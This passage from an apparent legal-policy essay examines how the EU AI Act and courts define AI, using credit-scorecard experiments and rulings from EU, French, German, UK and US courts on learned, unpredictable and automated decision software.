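The most disputed passage in the guidelines concerns regression. Linear regression fits the weights in formulas like the earlier one for credit risk. Logistic regression adds a step that turns the weighted sum *z* into a probability, *p = 1 / (1 + e^−z)*. A sum of 0 gives 50 per cent, and a sum of −2 gives about 12 per cent.

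In paragraph 42, the European Commission excludes from the definition any system that improves mathematical optimisation, or that speeds up or approximates established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". It says that these models "have the capacity to infer" but do not go beyond basic data processing, and that long-established use may be a sign of this.

This contradicts Recital 12, under which the capacity to infer takes a system beyond basic data processing. It also contradicts paragraph 46 of the guidelines, which defines basic data processing as software with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage, because regression learns its weights during development. Calling regression "optimisation" doesn't distinguish it from other machine learning, as Poretschkin and Naeven point out. Fitting a regression means searching for the weights that make the error smallest, but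 so does training any other machine-learning model.

The Commission's supporting reasons are no better. It lists fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as an example of AI, and banks have used neural networks to detect card fraud since the 1990s, so a long history of use can't distinguish regression from AI. In paragraph 49 the Commission also excludes systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. Read literally, this would exclude a neural network trained so badly that it does no better than a simple average.

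A narrower reading of paragraph 42 avoids most of these problems. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the paragraph covers only tools for speeding up calculations. The Commission's examples, a learned component that approximates clouds inside a weather model and software that allocates a satellite's bandwidth, are both tools of this kind. Paragraph 45 distinguishes adjustments that make a system run faster from adjustments to its "decision making models". Regression that scores people for loans or benefits is a decision-making model, so on this reading it is still AI.

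This reading is probably better because it fits both the examples and the recital, but not everybody has adopted it. Data Protection Report expected organisations to welcome the suggestion that regression might be out of scope, and industry representatives had repeatedly told the Commission that they doubted logistic regression was AI. A lender that relies on the generous reading risks the Court of Justice following the wording of the recital instead of the non-binding guidelines.

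### Five levels of learning

Poretschkin and Naeven read Article 3 and Recital 12 together as covering systems in which data at least partly shaped the form of the link between input and output. The Act doesn't specify how large that part must be, so they describe five levels, ranked by how much the data shaped the link. The levels apply to systems that learn, not just to regression, but they don't apply to logic- and knowledge-based systems.

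| Level | What the data decide | Example from lending |
|---|---|---|
| 0: fixed mapping | Nothing | A manager decides that two missed payments mean refusal |
| 1: fitted parameters | The numbers in a formula whose form people chose | Past loans set the weights for income and missed payments |
| 2: selection among structures | Which of several ready-made versions to use | A program tries ten possible questions and keeps the six that predict best |
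| 3: construction of structure | The form of the rule itself | A program works out which questions to ask, in what order, and where to put the cut-offs |
| 4: learned representation | The features in which the system describes a case | A neural network finds its own patterns in raw payment records |

Level 3 has two branches. At 3a, a person can read the resulting rule, such as a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions). At 3b, there is no explicit rule to read. For example, a program may refuse a loan applicant because the past borrowers most like her defaulted.

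The scheme develops a distinction that the statistician Leo Breiman drew in 2001 between statisticians who choose the form of a model and use data to estimate its numbers, and those who let an algorithm find the form. The researchers also considered the VC dimension, a purely mathematical measure of how wide a range of rules a learning program can choose from. They left it out because it can be hard to calculate, which would also make it a poor legal test.

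The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 is a matter of degree. Suppose a program may cut the range from 0 to 100 only at whole numbers. There are 99 ways to place one cut, 4,851 ways to place two, and over 15 trillion ways to place ten. With one or two cuts, the program uses the data to choose from a list that people could have written out, which is Level 2. With ten, nobody could have written the list, so the rule in effect comes from the data, which is Level 3.

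### Where the legal line could fall

Poretschkin and Naeven are sure only that Level 0 is not AI under the Act and that Levels 3 and 4 are. The legal line could fall between Levels 0 and 1, 1 and 2, or 2 and 3.

If the threshold falls just above Level 0, the definition covers every system in which a program fitted at least one number to data. Both credit scorecards among the ten test systems would then count as AI, and so would a café owner's spreadsheet that fits a trend line to last summer's ice-cream sales. Even such a broad definition would burden the café very little, because the Act attaches its heavy duties to listed uses, and the European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements.

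If the line falls between Levels 1 and 2, the law would not cover plain regression, which is consistent with the generous reading of paragraph 42. It would then cover a lender whose software chooses which questions to score, but not one whose analyst chooses the same questions from the same statistics.

A test that drew the line between Levels 2 and 3 would require the rule to be constructed from data. It would exclude the scorecard in which only the points came from past loans, and cover the one with machine-chosen cut-offs. Poretschkin and Naeven find that Level 3 closely fits the recital's phrase about deriving models or algorithms from data.

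The wording nevertheless favours the lowest line, because a fitted formula is a model that a program derived from data. The Act's list of high-risk uses also includes credit scoring, which lenders often do with logistic regression, so a definition without regression would exclude many of the systems that lawmakers had in mind. The strongest argument against the lowest line comes from the drafting history. Lawmakers dropped a list that included general statistical procedures after critics called it too wide, and a line just above Level 0 would bring many of those procedures back.

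### Two scorecards from the same loans

To try out the levels, Poretschkin and Naeven built two credit scorecards. A scorecard gives applicants points for the band they fall into on each question, such as income, and adds the points up. The data came from *Give Me Some Credit*, a 2011 competition on the data-science site Kaggle, and cover 150,000 borrowers, with ten facts about each and a record of whether they fell at least 90 days behind on a payment. The researchers dropped age and number of dependants for fairness. They kept 30 per cent of the borrowers for testing and built both scorecards on the other 105,000, of whom about 6.7 per cent had defaulted.

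Much of the work was the same for both scorecards. Each band had to hold at least 5 per cent of borrowers and include both defaulters and good payers, and points generally had to move in one sensible direction, such as upwards with income. The researchers then replaced each band with its "weight of evidence", which is *ln(share of all good payers in the band ÷ share of all defaulters in the band)*. In one working table, the band for monthly incomes of 9,900 or more held 13.7 per cent of the good payers and 8.7 per cent of the defaulters, so its weight was ln(13.7 ÷ 8.7), or about 0.45. Logistic regression set how much each question counted. Finally, the researchers converted the results into points, with every 20 points doubling the odds that the borrower would not default.

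The scorecards differed in who chose the bands and the questions. For the semi-automated scorecard, a decision-tree program chose the bands by reducing entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is 1 for a group split evenly between defaulters and good payers, about 0.47 for a group with one defaulter in ten, and 0 for a group with no defaulters. The program found the cut-off that lowered entropy most, then repeated the search within each part until the rules about bands stopped it. Another routine added questions one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the predictions, and stopped when the gain became too small.

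For the manual scorecard, the researchers started with bands of equal size and looked at the default rate in each. They moved the cut-offs by hand, usually to round numbers, and dropped questions whose answers they could not group into bands with an intuitive explanation. Of the rest, they kept every question whose "information value", a measure of how well its bands separate defaulters from good payers, was at least 0.02.

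They compared the results on the test borrowers using two measures. Suppose a scorecard ranks ten borrowers from riskiest to safest, and the two who later default are first and fourth. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen good payer. There are 16 pairs of a defaulter and a good payer, and the scorecard ranks 14 of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5. Average precision is higher when fewer good payers rank above the defaulters. At each defaulter's place in the ranking, it takes the share of borrowers up to that point who defaulted, then averages those shares. Here they are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 0.75. Guessing would score about the same as the share of defaulters in the data, which is roughly 0.07 for the study's borrowers.

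| | Semi-automated scorecard | Manual scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the bands | A decision-tree program (Level 3a) | People (Level 0) |
| Who chose the questions | A step-by-step selection program (Level 2) | People, using a fixed threshold |
| Who set the weights | Logistic regression (Level 1) | Logistic regression (Level 1) |
| Average precision | 0.3737 | 0.3602 |
| AUROC | 0.8517 | 0.8502 |
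| Level of the whole system | 3a | 1 |

The gap in AUROC amounts to 15 pairs of borrowers in 10,000. The researchers report a single split of one data set, so that advantage might disappear on other data. The two scorecards share five of their six questions and use the same bands for late payments. Yet if the legal line falls anywhere between Level 1 and Level 3, one scorecard counts as AI and the other does not.

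### One component decides for the whole system

The two scorecards get different levels because Poretschkin and Naeven also apply the rule that a system takes the level of its highest-level component. Some such rule is necessary because the final step in both scorecards is logistic regression, so an inspector who looked only there would put both at Level 1 and overlook the program that built the bands. The band-building program alone isn't an AI system either, since it makes no predictions about anybody. In its draft high-risk guidelines, the European Commission similarly treats linked AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person.

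Taken literally, though, the highest-level rule is too broad. A lender might add a small language model that corrects the spelling of street names on application forms. That component is at Level 4, but it does not affect anyone's score. A statute would have to limit the rule to components that shape the outcome and define what counts as shaping it.

People can also lower a system's level by intervening. On the semi-automated scorecard, two neighbouring income bands both deduct three points, and an analyst would probably merge them. Poretschkin and Naeven say the system would stay at Level 3a, because the scorecard would keep the program's structure. If the analyst replaced all the machine's cut-offs with her own, she would remove the machine's contribution. They don't discuss an analyst who rounds the program's cut-off of 3,332.50 to 3,300, and this omission leaves lenders an opportunity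 to disguise learned logic as human judgement.

Data also shaped the manual scorecard. The researchers adjusted its cut-offs using a table of default rates, trying to raise the information value, which is a slower version of the program's search. They kept every question with an information value above 0.02, so the data selected questions from a fixed list, which looks a lot like Level 2. The logic of both scorecards came from data on the same 105,000 borrowers, and the levels mainly depend on whether a program or a person did the searching.

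### What the applicant and the lender get

The semi-automated scorecard would be a high-risk AI system, and from December 2027 its supplier would have to meet the Act's high-risk duties. This would be true even if a bank employee approved each loan, because the European Commission regards human involvement as irrelevant to whether a credit-scoring system is high-risk. If the legal line were drawn above Level 1, applicants scored by the manual scorecard would have none of these protections, though discrimination and data protection law would still apply. Applicants could not tell which kind of scorecard the lender had used.

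The two scorecards would sometimes score the same person differently. A borrower using 55 per cent of their available credit gets 0 points for it on the manual scorecard and loses 12 on the semi-automated one. Since 20 points double the odds of repayment, losing 12 cuts the estimated odds by about a third. This borrower would do better on the manual scorecard, while others would do better on the semi-automated one. The levels don't show which scorecard treats people more fairly, and neither does the AUROC, which measures only how well a scorecard ranks borrowers overall.

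If the line were above Level 1, a lender could avoid the compliance costs by having analysts set the bands by hand, with almost no loss of accuracy. If the line were just above Level 0, this would not help the lender, because the manual scorecard also has fitted weights. The choice matters more as banks use more AI. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong rise in European banks' use of AI between 2023 and 2024, including for credit scoring.

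### The case for the test

The main advantage of a learned-logic test is that the builder can usually answer it from development records, which show whether the developers fitted any part of the program to data, which data they used, and who chose the cut-offs. Nobody has to sample 200 cases or argue about margins of error. The test therefore meets Schuett's criterion of practicability better than an unpredictability test does, at least as long as the records survive and the builder is willing to show them.

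The test also responds to a difference in accountability. If a manager decides that two missed payments mean refusal, a rejected applicant can ask her why, and a court can judge her reasons. Nobody chose 3,332.50 as the income cut-off on the semi-automated scorecard, and the only explanation for it is that it separated past borrowers best. Rules learned from past records can also repeat unfair patterns in them without anybody intending it, and duties to check training data are meant to address that danger.

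Learning and opacity do not always go together, however. Anyone can read both scorecards and add up the points by hand, even though one of them reaches Level 3a. Only at Level 3b is there no explicit rule to read. A drafter concerned only with opacity would therefore draw the line between 3a and 3b, but no reading of the Act puts it there. She would also have to deal with hand-written programs so large that nobody understands them any longer, which a learned-logic test leaves out.

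### The case against it

The main objection is that the test depends on how a system was made, not on how it affects people. Suppose an analyst at another bank, working only from experience, wrote down exactly the points on the semi-automated scorecard. Both banks would give applicants the same scores and make the same decisions, but only one would be using AI. A law meant to protect applicants has no good reason to treat the two banks differently, except in duties that concern the training data.

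History is also hard to separate into human and learned parts. Insurers' mortality tables come from records of deaths, and doctors' cut-offs for high blood pressure come from studies of patients. An official who sets an income limit for a benefit has probably looked at income statistics. If "defined solely by natural persons" meant untouched by data, almost no rule would qualify, so the phrase has to mean that no program did the deriving. A clause could put this directly: *A system falls within this Act if a computer program, by fitting to data, set any weight, cut-off or choice of inputs in the rule that determines its outputs.*

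Such a clause avoids the verb "infers" and sets the threshold just above Level 0, so it covers both of the researchers' scorecards. It would also cover the typed-out copy of a learned rule, because a program set the cut-offs. But it would need to come with a list of regulated uses. Otherwise, the café's ice-cream forecast would carry the same duties as a mortgage decision. Even then, it would miss a scorecard whose points a committee chose entirely by hand, no matter how badly that scorecard treated applicants.

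## Proving it to a court: rulings on learned and unpredictable software

The people who build a program usually know whether a computer fitted any part of it to data. A judge has to learn this from others, often from an authority or a company with a stake in the answer. Between 2018 and 2026, four high courts in Europe ruled on self-learning software or neural networks by deciding what a statute allowed or what one of its words meant. None of them tested a program. In the three cases about public authorities, the judges also made the authorities responsible for documenting or explaining what their software did.

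### Air passengers and "pre-determined" criteria

A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send booking data to a special unit in each member state. The unit looks for passengers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, using software that compares the data with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria". An officer must check each match by hand before passing it on. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide which methods the phrase "pre-determined criteria" permits.

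The Court held that they exclude self-learning systems, or "machine learning", that can change the assessment process, including the criteria and their weighting, without human intervention or review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit gives three points for a ticket paid in cash and two for a booking made on the day of travel, and flags anyone with four or more. A self-learning system might find that recent offenders mostly booked late, and raise late booking to four points. It would then flag everyone who had booked late, although no officer had decided that late booking alone was suspicious.

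Regardless of the wording, if nobody can tell why the program picked out a passenger, the officer reviewing the match has no basis for assessing it, and the passenger can't show a judge that the result was discriminatory. The Court therefore also thought that such software might deprive passengers of the effective remedy in court that EU law guarantees.

It is harder to apply the ruling to a model that learned once and then stopped, such as a frozen neural network trained on past smuggling cases. The Court may have excluded only systems that can change without human review, which a frozen network can't do, or it may have excluded machine learning altogether. The Court's reasoning about remedies supports the broader reading, because a frozen network is as opaque as one that is still learning. The rest of the judgment supports it too. Under the directive, the unit itself sets the criteria,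 in cooperation with the police and other authorities. The Court added that the criteria must take account of circumstances in a passenger's favour as well as against, and that each regular review should try to reduce false alarms. An officer can check whether a points table meets these requirements, but can't check the millions of numbers in a network this way.

A points table with weights fitted to past cases would probably pass if officers had examined and adopted it. The Court allows units to use findings from experience about how offenders prepare and make their journeys, and it didn't require the authorities to gather that experience without a computer.

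The Court needed no evidence about any country's software for this ruling, so it left the facts to national authorities and judges. The units have to keep records of all the processing, including the officers' reviews. During the administrative procedure, an authority may withhold the criteria and the programs from a passenger, but it must make sure that the passenger understands enough about how they work to decide whether to sue. Once the case is in court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs work. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk.

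"Pre-determined" is useful to a drafter because it refers to a decision made at a particular time. A judge can ask for the document that fixed the criteria and compare its date with the date of the flight. A clause could make this explicit: *The authority must record all criteria and their weights before applying them, and only a named officer may change them.* That would prohibit the overnight change to the points for late booking. It wouldn't reliably exclude a neural network, though, because an officer could save a file with millions of weights, sign for it and still comply.

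### Algorithms that revise their own rules

France's Conseil constitutionnel (2018), which can review statutes before they come into force, had faced a similar argument four years earlier. A new data protection law allowed public authorities to make decisions about individuals on the basis of an algorithm alone. The challengers objected that some algorithms teach themselves and can revise the rules they apply, so an authority using one would not know which rules had produced its decision. They also argued that because nobody can determine such rules in advance, the authority could not meet the French legal requirement to publish regulations. The objection combined the concerns behind a learned-logic test and an unpredictability test.

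The Conseil upheld the law but read the provision narrowly, as letting an authority apply only rules and criteria it has defined in advance. The authority must also have enough command of the algorithm, and of any changes to it, to explain to the person concerned how it handled their case, "in detail and in an intelligible form" (in translation). The Conseil therefore concluded that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

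This is a narrow ban. A city could still retrain its housing model every month if officials controlled and approved each new version, and the ban doesn't cover a frozen model because it doesn't revise anything. But the duty to explain can also restrict frozen models. Suppose the housing office ranks applicants with a scorecard whose cut-offs a program chose. An official can tell an applicant that she lost 12 points because she had moved house twice in a year, and she can dispute it. With a frozen neural network, the official could hand over every weight and every step of the arithmetic, and the applicant would still not have an intelligible explanation. The city would therefore have trouble using the network as the sole basis for its decisions.

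An applicant therefore doesn't need to prove how the algorithm was built. She can ask for an explanation, and if the authority can't give one, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. The Conseil treated secrecy the same way. The authority must disclose the algorithm's main characteristics on request, and if it can't reveal how the algorithm works without breaching a secret protected by French law on access to documents, it may not base a decision solely on that algorithm.

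Further safeguards apply to any algorithm, learned or not. The person can appeal within the administration, which must then decide without relying solely on the algorithm, and a judge can order the authority to disclose the algorithm's characteristics. The authority also may not use sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, in decisions made by an algorithm alone. All these limits concern decisions that rest on the algorithm alone, so an authority may avoid them by involving an official, provided that judges accept that the official has a real part in the decision.

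### Police data in Hesse and Hamburg

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, a program from the American company Palantir, to search police data. The following year its parliament passed a law authorising the searches, and Hamburg later adopted nearly the same text. Eleven people complained to the German Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled on both laws in *Automated data analysis* (2023). The Court had to decide whether the police could use automated analysis to prevent serious crimes before there was any specific sign of danger.

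The Court heard that 2,099 people in Hesse had access to the software and that the police used it in about 14,000 cases a year, roughly 12,000 of them under the disputed power. Hamburg had not used its law. According to *Artificial intelligence in court*, from the research institute bidt, Hesse's program did not involve AI, but the wording of the law would have allowed it, so the judges set their standards on the assumption that the police might use AI.

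The Court judged how serious the intrusion was by what the laws permitted rather than by the authorities' actual practice, even if the police didn't intend to use every possibility and the technology for some of them didn't exist yet. So an affidavit that the present software doesn't learn would have made no difference. For the same reason, the police can't fix an overly broad law by configuring their system cautiously. The legislature has to write the main restrictions into the statute.

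Hamburg's lawmakers changed one noun in their draft law to show that they were not authorising self-learning algorithms to evaluate information on their own. The draft, like Hesse's, referred to data analysis (*Datenanalyse*). The final version used *Datenauswertung*, which the Court's English translation renders as "data interpretation". The Court saw no significant difference between the two words. The law also still listed purposes that required data mining, meaning searches for unknown patterns in large collections of data.

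The Court considers the intrusion mildest when an officer enters a person's details and the software looks for matches. It becomes more serious as the software takes more steps without a human prompt, or looks for statistical oddities without any initial suspicion. An automated assessment of how dangerous a particular person is makes the intrusion especially serious. Self-learning systems can also be particularly intrusive, because they refine the profiles that officers use or create new ones, and it can become very difficult to check how they reached a result.

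Lawmakers can therefore either limit serious forms of analysis to cases with an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty, meaning that specific facts must point to a type of incident and to the people involved, or allow analysis earlier. If they allow it earlier, the statute itself must restrict the data and methods and expressly rule out self-learning systems. The disputed parts of both laws did neither. The Court declared Hamburg's provision void but let Hesse keep its provision until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under much stricter conditions, including a written justification for each search.

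A ban on "self-learning systems" alone would leave some doubt about whether it covered frozen models. The judgment contrasts systems that evolve with deterministic systems that are "rigidly programmed", and a frozen neural network is neither. The concern about software that creates new profiles applies to such a network, since training created its profile of a suspect, but the police could argue that the software no longer learns. The clause on fitted weights and cut-offs in the discussion of credit scorecards would remove this doubt if it referred to search criteria instead.

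The Court recognised that a deterministic program can also be too complex for officers or the people affected to check. A hand-written program might start with one suspect, find everybody linked to him by an address, a phone number or a police report, and repeat the search for each of them. If every person has 20 links to new people, the third round alone adds 8,000. The program has learned nothing and gives the same result for the same data, but it can draw thousands of uninvolved people into an investigation. The Court suggested limiting how many matching steps such software may take without human intervention. That limit would work equally well for a learned system.

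### A neural network is a program

A British patent case about neural networks seems at first to undermine learned-logic tests altogether. Emotional Perception AI applied for a patent on a system that recommends music, videos or other files likely to produce an emotional response similar to that of a file the user already likes. A neural network learns to do this from the files' measurable physical properties. British patent law, like the European Patent Convention, excludes "programs for computers ... as such", so the company had an interest in showing that its network was not a program.

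In *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), the UK Supreme Court had to decide, among other things, whether a neural network is a program for a computer. The Patent Office had rejected the company's patent application in 2022, the High Court sided with the company in 2023, and the Court of Appeal reversed the High Court's decision in 2024.

The parties disputed the meaning of "program" and "computer" rather than how the network worked. The company argued that a computer needs a central processor that carries out logical instructions one after another, and that a program is such a sequence of instructions. A neural network has no such sequence, and an engineer can build a network directly into a circuit without a central processor. The head of the Patent Office replied that the weights are the machine's program because they make it perform its task.

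The Court of Appeal had defined a computer as any machine that processes information. The Supreme Court found this too wide because it would cover a basic oven, a smoke detector and an old-fashioned jukebox, according to NIPC Law's *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller in the Supreme Court* (2026). But the judges also would not limit the term to today's digital computers, since that would leave out analogue and quantum machines. They defined a program as a set of instructions that a computer of any kind can follow to manipulate data in a desired way. Under that definition, the whole network is a program, whatever hardware runs it.

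According to the headnotes in IPPT's *Artificial Neural Networks are "programs for computers"* (2026), a neural network is still a program for a computer after developers have frozen its weights and built them into a circuit. The headnotes also reject any legal distinction between "instructions created by a computer and those created by a human being", a distinction that a learned-logic test depends on.

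The Supreme Court's ruling creates a problem for definitions that contrast AI with programmed software. If a statute covered "systems that do not operate by following a program", a supplier of a neural network could now cite the ruling to argue that its product does follow one. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's idea of outputs that nobody "programmed" in advance is open to the same argument, although the Taskforce was asking whether anyone had settled the output, not whether the machine followed instructions. Definitions based on who or what wrote the instructions avoid the problem. For example, the AI Act's recital refers to rules "defined solely by natural persons", which assumes that both AI and conventional software follow rules.

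There are good reasons not to apply the ruling outside patent law. The judges were interpreting one exclusion in a treaty, and they wanted to keep British law in line with the European Patent Office. That exclusion depends on what kind of thing the applicant wants to monopolise, so it doesn't matter whether a person wrote the instructions or a machine learned them. The distinction may matter in a law on hiring or credit, for example if the law requires somebody to check the training data. The ruling doesn't stop Parliament from making it explicitly.

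The Supreme Court allowed the company's appeal even though it found that a neural network is a program. A neural network can only run on some kind of hardware, and the patent claims also mentioned a database, a communications network and a user's device. That was enough to show that the claims were not for a program "as such". Parker and Kritharidis (2026), in *Emotional Perception AI v. Comptroller General*, note that the Court called this a "very low hurdle". The case went back to the Patent Office, which must now filter out the features that contribute nothing technical and then decide whether the rest is new and inventive. Under this wide definition of "program", whether an invention can be patented depends mostly on these later steps, just as the obligations under the EU's AI Act depend mostly on its list of high-risk uses and not on its definition of AI.

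To reach this result, the Supreme Court abandoned guidance that English courts had followed since 2006. Twenty years of case law hadn't settled the meaning of this technical term, so drafters who leave a term vague may find that courts don't settle it either.

### Six hundred prompts

Courts have had fewer occasions to decide whether software is unpredictable. One American case comes close, although it concerns copyright in a picture and nobody disputes that AI was involved. In 2022 Jason Allen won a prize at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image he made with Midjourney, a program that turns written prompts into pictures. He then applied to register the copyright. According to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*, the US Copyright Office asked him to exclude the parts Midjourney had generated. He refused,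 and the Office rejected his application because it couldn't separate the AI-generated material from his own contribution.

American copyright law protects only works with a human author. Allen says he used more than 600 prompts to create and edit the image. The law firm McBrayer reports that the Copyright Office rejected his application three times, finding too little human authorship. He sued in September 2024 and asked the judge in August 2025 to decide the case without a trial. The Office asked for a ruling in its own favor, also without a trial, in its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 16 January. McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending on 28 May, when Faegre Drinker published *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). In a separate case,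 the US Supreme Court had declined to reconsider a ruling that an AI system cannot itself be an author.

Allen can prove the number of prompts from his records, and it shows how much effort he put in, but not how far the prompts determined the picture. Someone who rolls two dice until they show a double six also makes an effort without controlling how the dice fall. Allen's supporters could answer that a photographer who takes 600 pictures of a storm and keeps the best one owns the copyright without controlling the lightning. The comparison helps him only partly, because the photographer also chooses the position, the lens and the moment.

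An expert could get some idea of how much control Allen had by running his prompts again with different random starting points. If every version had the same composition, figures and lighting, Allen could say that his words had fixed them. If the versions had little in common, the finished image would owe more to chance and to his selection. The expert could also change one phrase at a time and see whether the picture changed accordingly. Ideally, the expert would use the same version of Midjourney as Allen, which the company may have since replaced.

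Predictability here means predictability to the user. Even if Midjourney's engineers could accurately forecast how often their program produces a certain kind of picture, that would not make Allen an author. A legislator who borrowed a standard of control from copyright law would therefore be testing whether the user, rather than an outside expert, could predict the output.

### Records, experts and secrets

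Proving that software's logic was learned relies mostly on development records, while proving that the software is unpredictable relies mostly on testing it with new inputs. In a lawsuit, it also matters who has the evidence.

| Disputed fact | Evidence that could settle it | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A program fitted weights or cut-offs to data | Training code, data sets and earlier versions | The developer |
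| The software changes while in use | Dated copies of its rules and weights | The developer or the organisation using it |
| A person approved each change | Signed and dated approvals | The organisation using it |
| An outsider can predict the output | A trial on cases the outsider has not seen | Nobody, until an expert runs the trial |
| Someone can explain a decision to the person affected | The explanation itself | The organisation using it |

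A judge can assess an explanation without much technical help, which is an advantage of the French approach. If an official can't tell the housing applicant why she lost 12 points, no expert needs to testify about the algorithm. For the other facts in the table, an expert may still have to interpret the records. A file of weights alone, for example, doesn't show whether a person typed them in or a program fitted them.

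Records help little unless they are kept in a usable form. In the German case, Hesse's interior ministry said that it excluded information from particularly intrusive surveillance, such as intercepted phone calls, when searching for possible future crimes. But everyone who addressed the point at the hearing agreed that the police did not, and could not, label data by source in their case management system, so it remained unclear how they could filter out this information. The same problem could arise under a learned-logic test if a supplier claimed that its analysts had chosen every cut-off themselves but had kept no record of how they did so.

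In an ordinary lawsuit, the person who relies on a fact generally has to prove it. If a rejected job applicant needs to show that an employer's software is AI, she has to prove something about code she has never seen, written by a company she may not be able to name. Since the supplier has the development records, a statute can help her by reversing the burden: *Software used to select job applicants counts as AI under this Act unless its supplier shows, from records made during development, that no computer program fitted any weight, cut-off or choice of inputs to data.*

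Reversing the burden of proof makes the supplier prove a negative, which is hard if the people who wrote an old benefits program have retired without leaving records. Without that proof, the program would fall under the law even if every rule in it came from a statute. A transitional clause could let suppliers of older software prove their case in other ways, for instance by tracing each rule to the regulation it implements. Lawmakers should also be careful about using a presumption in criminal cases, where the prosecution normally has to prove every part of the offence.

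Reversing the burden of proof would be harder to justify for an unpredictability test. A supplier with good records could cheaply rebut a presumption that its software's logic was learned, but to rebut a presumption of unpredictability it would need an independent trial like the one with 200 job applications. Makers of tax spreadsheets would have to pay for trials they were sure to pass, unless the statute exempted them by some other test.

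Public records can provide evidence even when a supplier is reluctant to. Emotional Perception AI described its network as something other than a program in order to get a patent, and explained in its application how the network learned. A firm trying to avoid AI regulation might instead describe its product as ordinary software. If it had already told a patent office or its investors that the product learned from data, a regulator could confront it with that statement. Advertising is weaker evidence, since firms also exaggerate how much AI their products contain.

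Courts have handled secrecy differently depending on what is at stake. The French rule makes the authority choose between keeping an algorithm secret and relying on it alone. The EU Court lets the authority keep its criteria from passengers until a case reaches a judge. This makes sense for border checks, because a smuggler who knew the criteria could book a different ticket to avoid them. Germany's Constitutional Court worried that people rarely find out that police software has examined their data, so few sue and judges seldom get to clarify the rules. It therefore required the authorities to document their criteria and publish them in general terms.

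These rulings concern public authorities, which have to justify their decisions to citizens. A private supplier can claim that its code is a trade secret, and a judge can't simply forbid it to sell the product. A presumption that the software is AI would largely avoid this conflict. The supplier could keep its development records confidential and accept the duties that apply to AI, or it could show the records to the judge or an independent expert under a duty of confidence. Either way, the rejected applicant would not have to reconstruct the software herself.

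## How the term "automated decision" has fared in court

Laws on automated decisions apply when a machine, with little human involvement, decides something important about a person, regardless of how the software works. This approach is older than either test for AI. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces it to a 1978 French law that stopped courts from basing assessments of someone's behaviour on automated processing alone. An EU directive extended the idea in 1995. Since 2018 it has applied across the EU as Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

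### Three conditions

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that have legal effects for them or affect them "similarly significantly". Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their reliability or their performance at work. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and its effect is serious enough. Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's recitals also mention the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

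None of these conditions concerns the technology, so Article 22 would treat Poretschkin and Naeven's two credit scorecards alike if a lender used them in the same way.

The CJEU calls Article 22 a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if the person affected never objects. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. A company relying on the contract or on consent must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result. Article 22 therefore often determines whether duties apply, as a definition of AI does.

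### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency. It assigns people to groups with similar characteristics and predicts that they will behave as others in the group have. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to show her the data it held about her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

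Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision. The CJEU held that it was, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

The GDPR doesn't define "decision". The CJEU read the word broadly because a recital says that a decision "may include a measure" with significant effects. The court dealt with the word "solely" in one paragraph, since everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. The score's effect was serious enough because the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank almost always refused the loan when it received a low score.

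The CJEU also considered who could explain the refusal. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to the applicant. The bank would owe her an explanation but generally couldn't give one, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores. Treating the score as a decision makes SCHUFA responsible for explaining it.

A bank employee may well have signed each refusal. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment as covering such refusals, because the employees followed the score almost every time. On that reading, a human's sign-off doesn't stop a decision from counting as automated if the score determines the outcome in practice.

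The judgment doesn't define "strongly". Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, of which 200 have low scores, and refuses 190 of those 200. That is 95 per cent, which is presumably "almost all". If it refused only 120, or 60 per cent, it would be unclear whether the bank drew strongly on the score. A court would also need to know what happened to the other 800 applicants. If the bank refused 456 of them, or 57 per cent, compared with 60 per cent of those with low scores, the score made almost no difference.

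Whether a score counts as an automated decision also depends on how the buyer uses it. SCHUFA might sell the same score to one bank that always follows it and another that gives it little weight, and only the first sale would involve an automated decision. SCHUFA may not know how its customers use its scores.

### What the company has to explain

A person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU had to decide what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad risk. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The company told her it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting".

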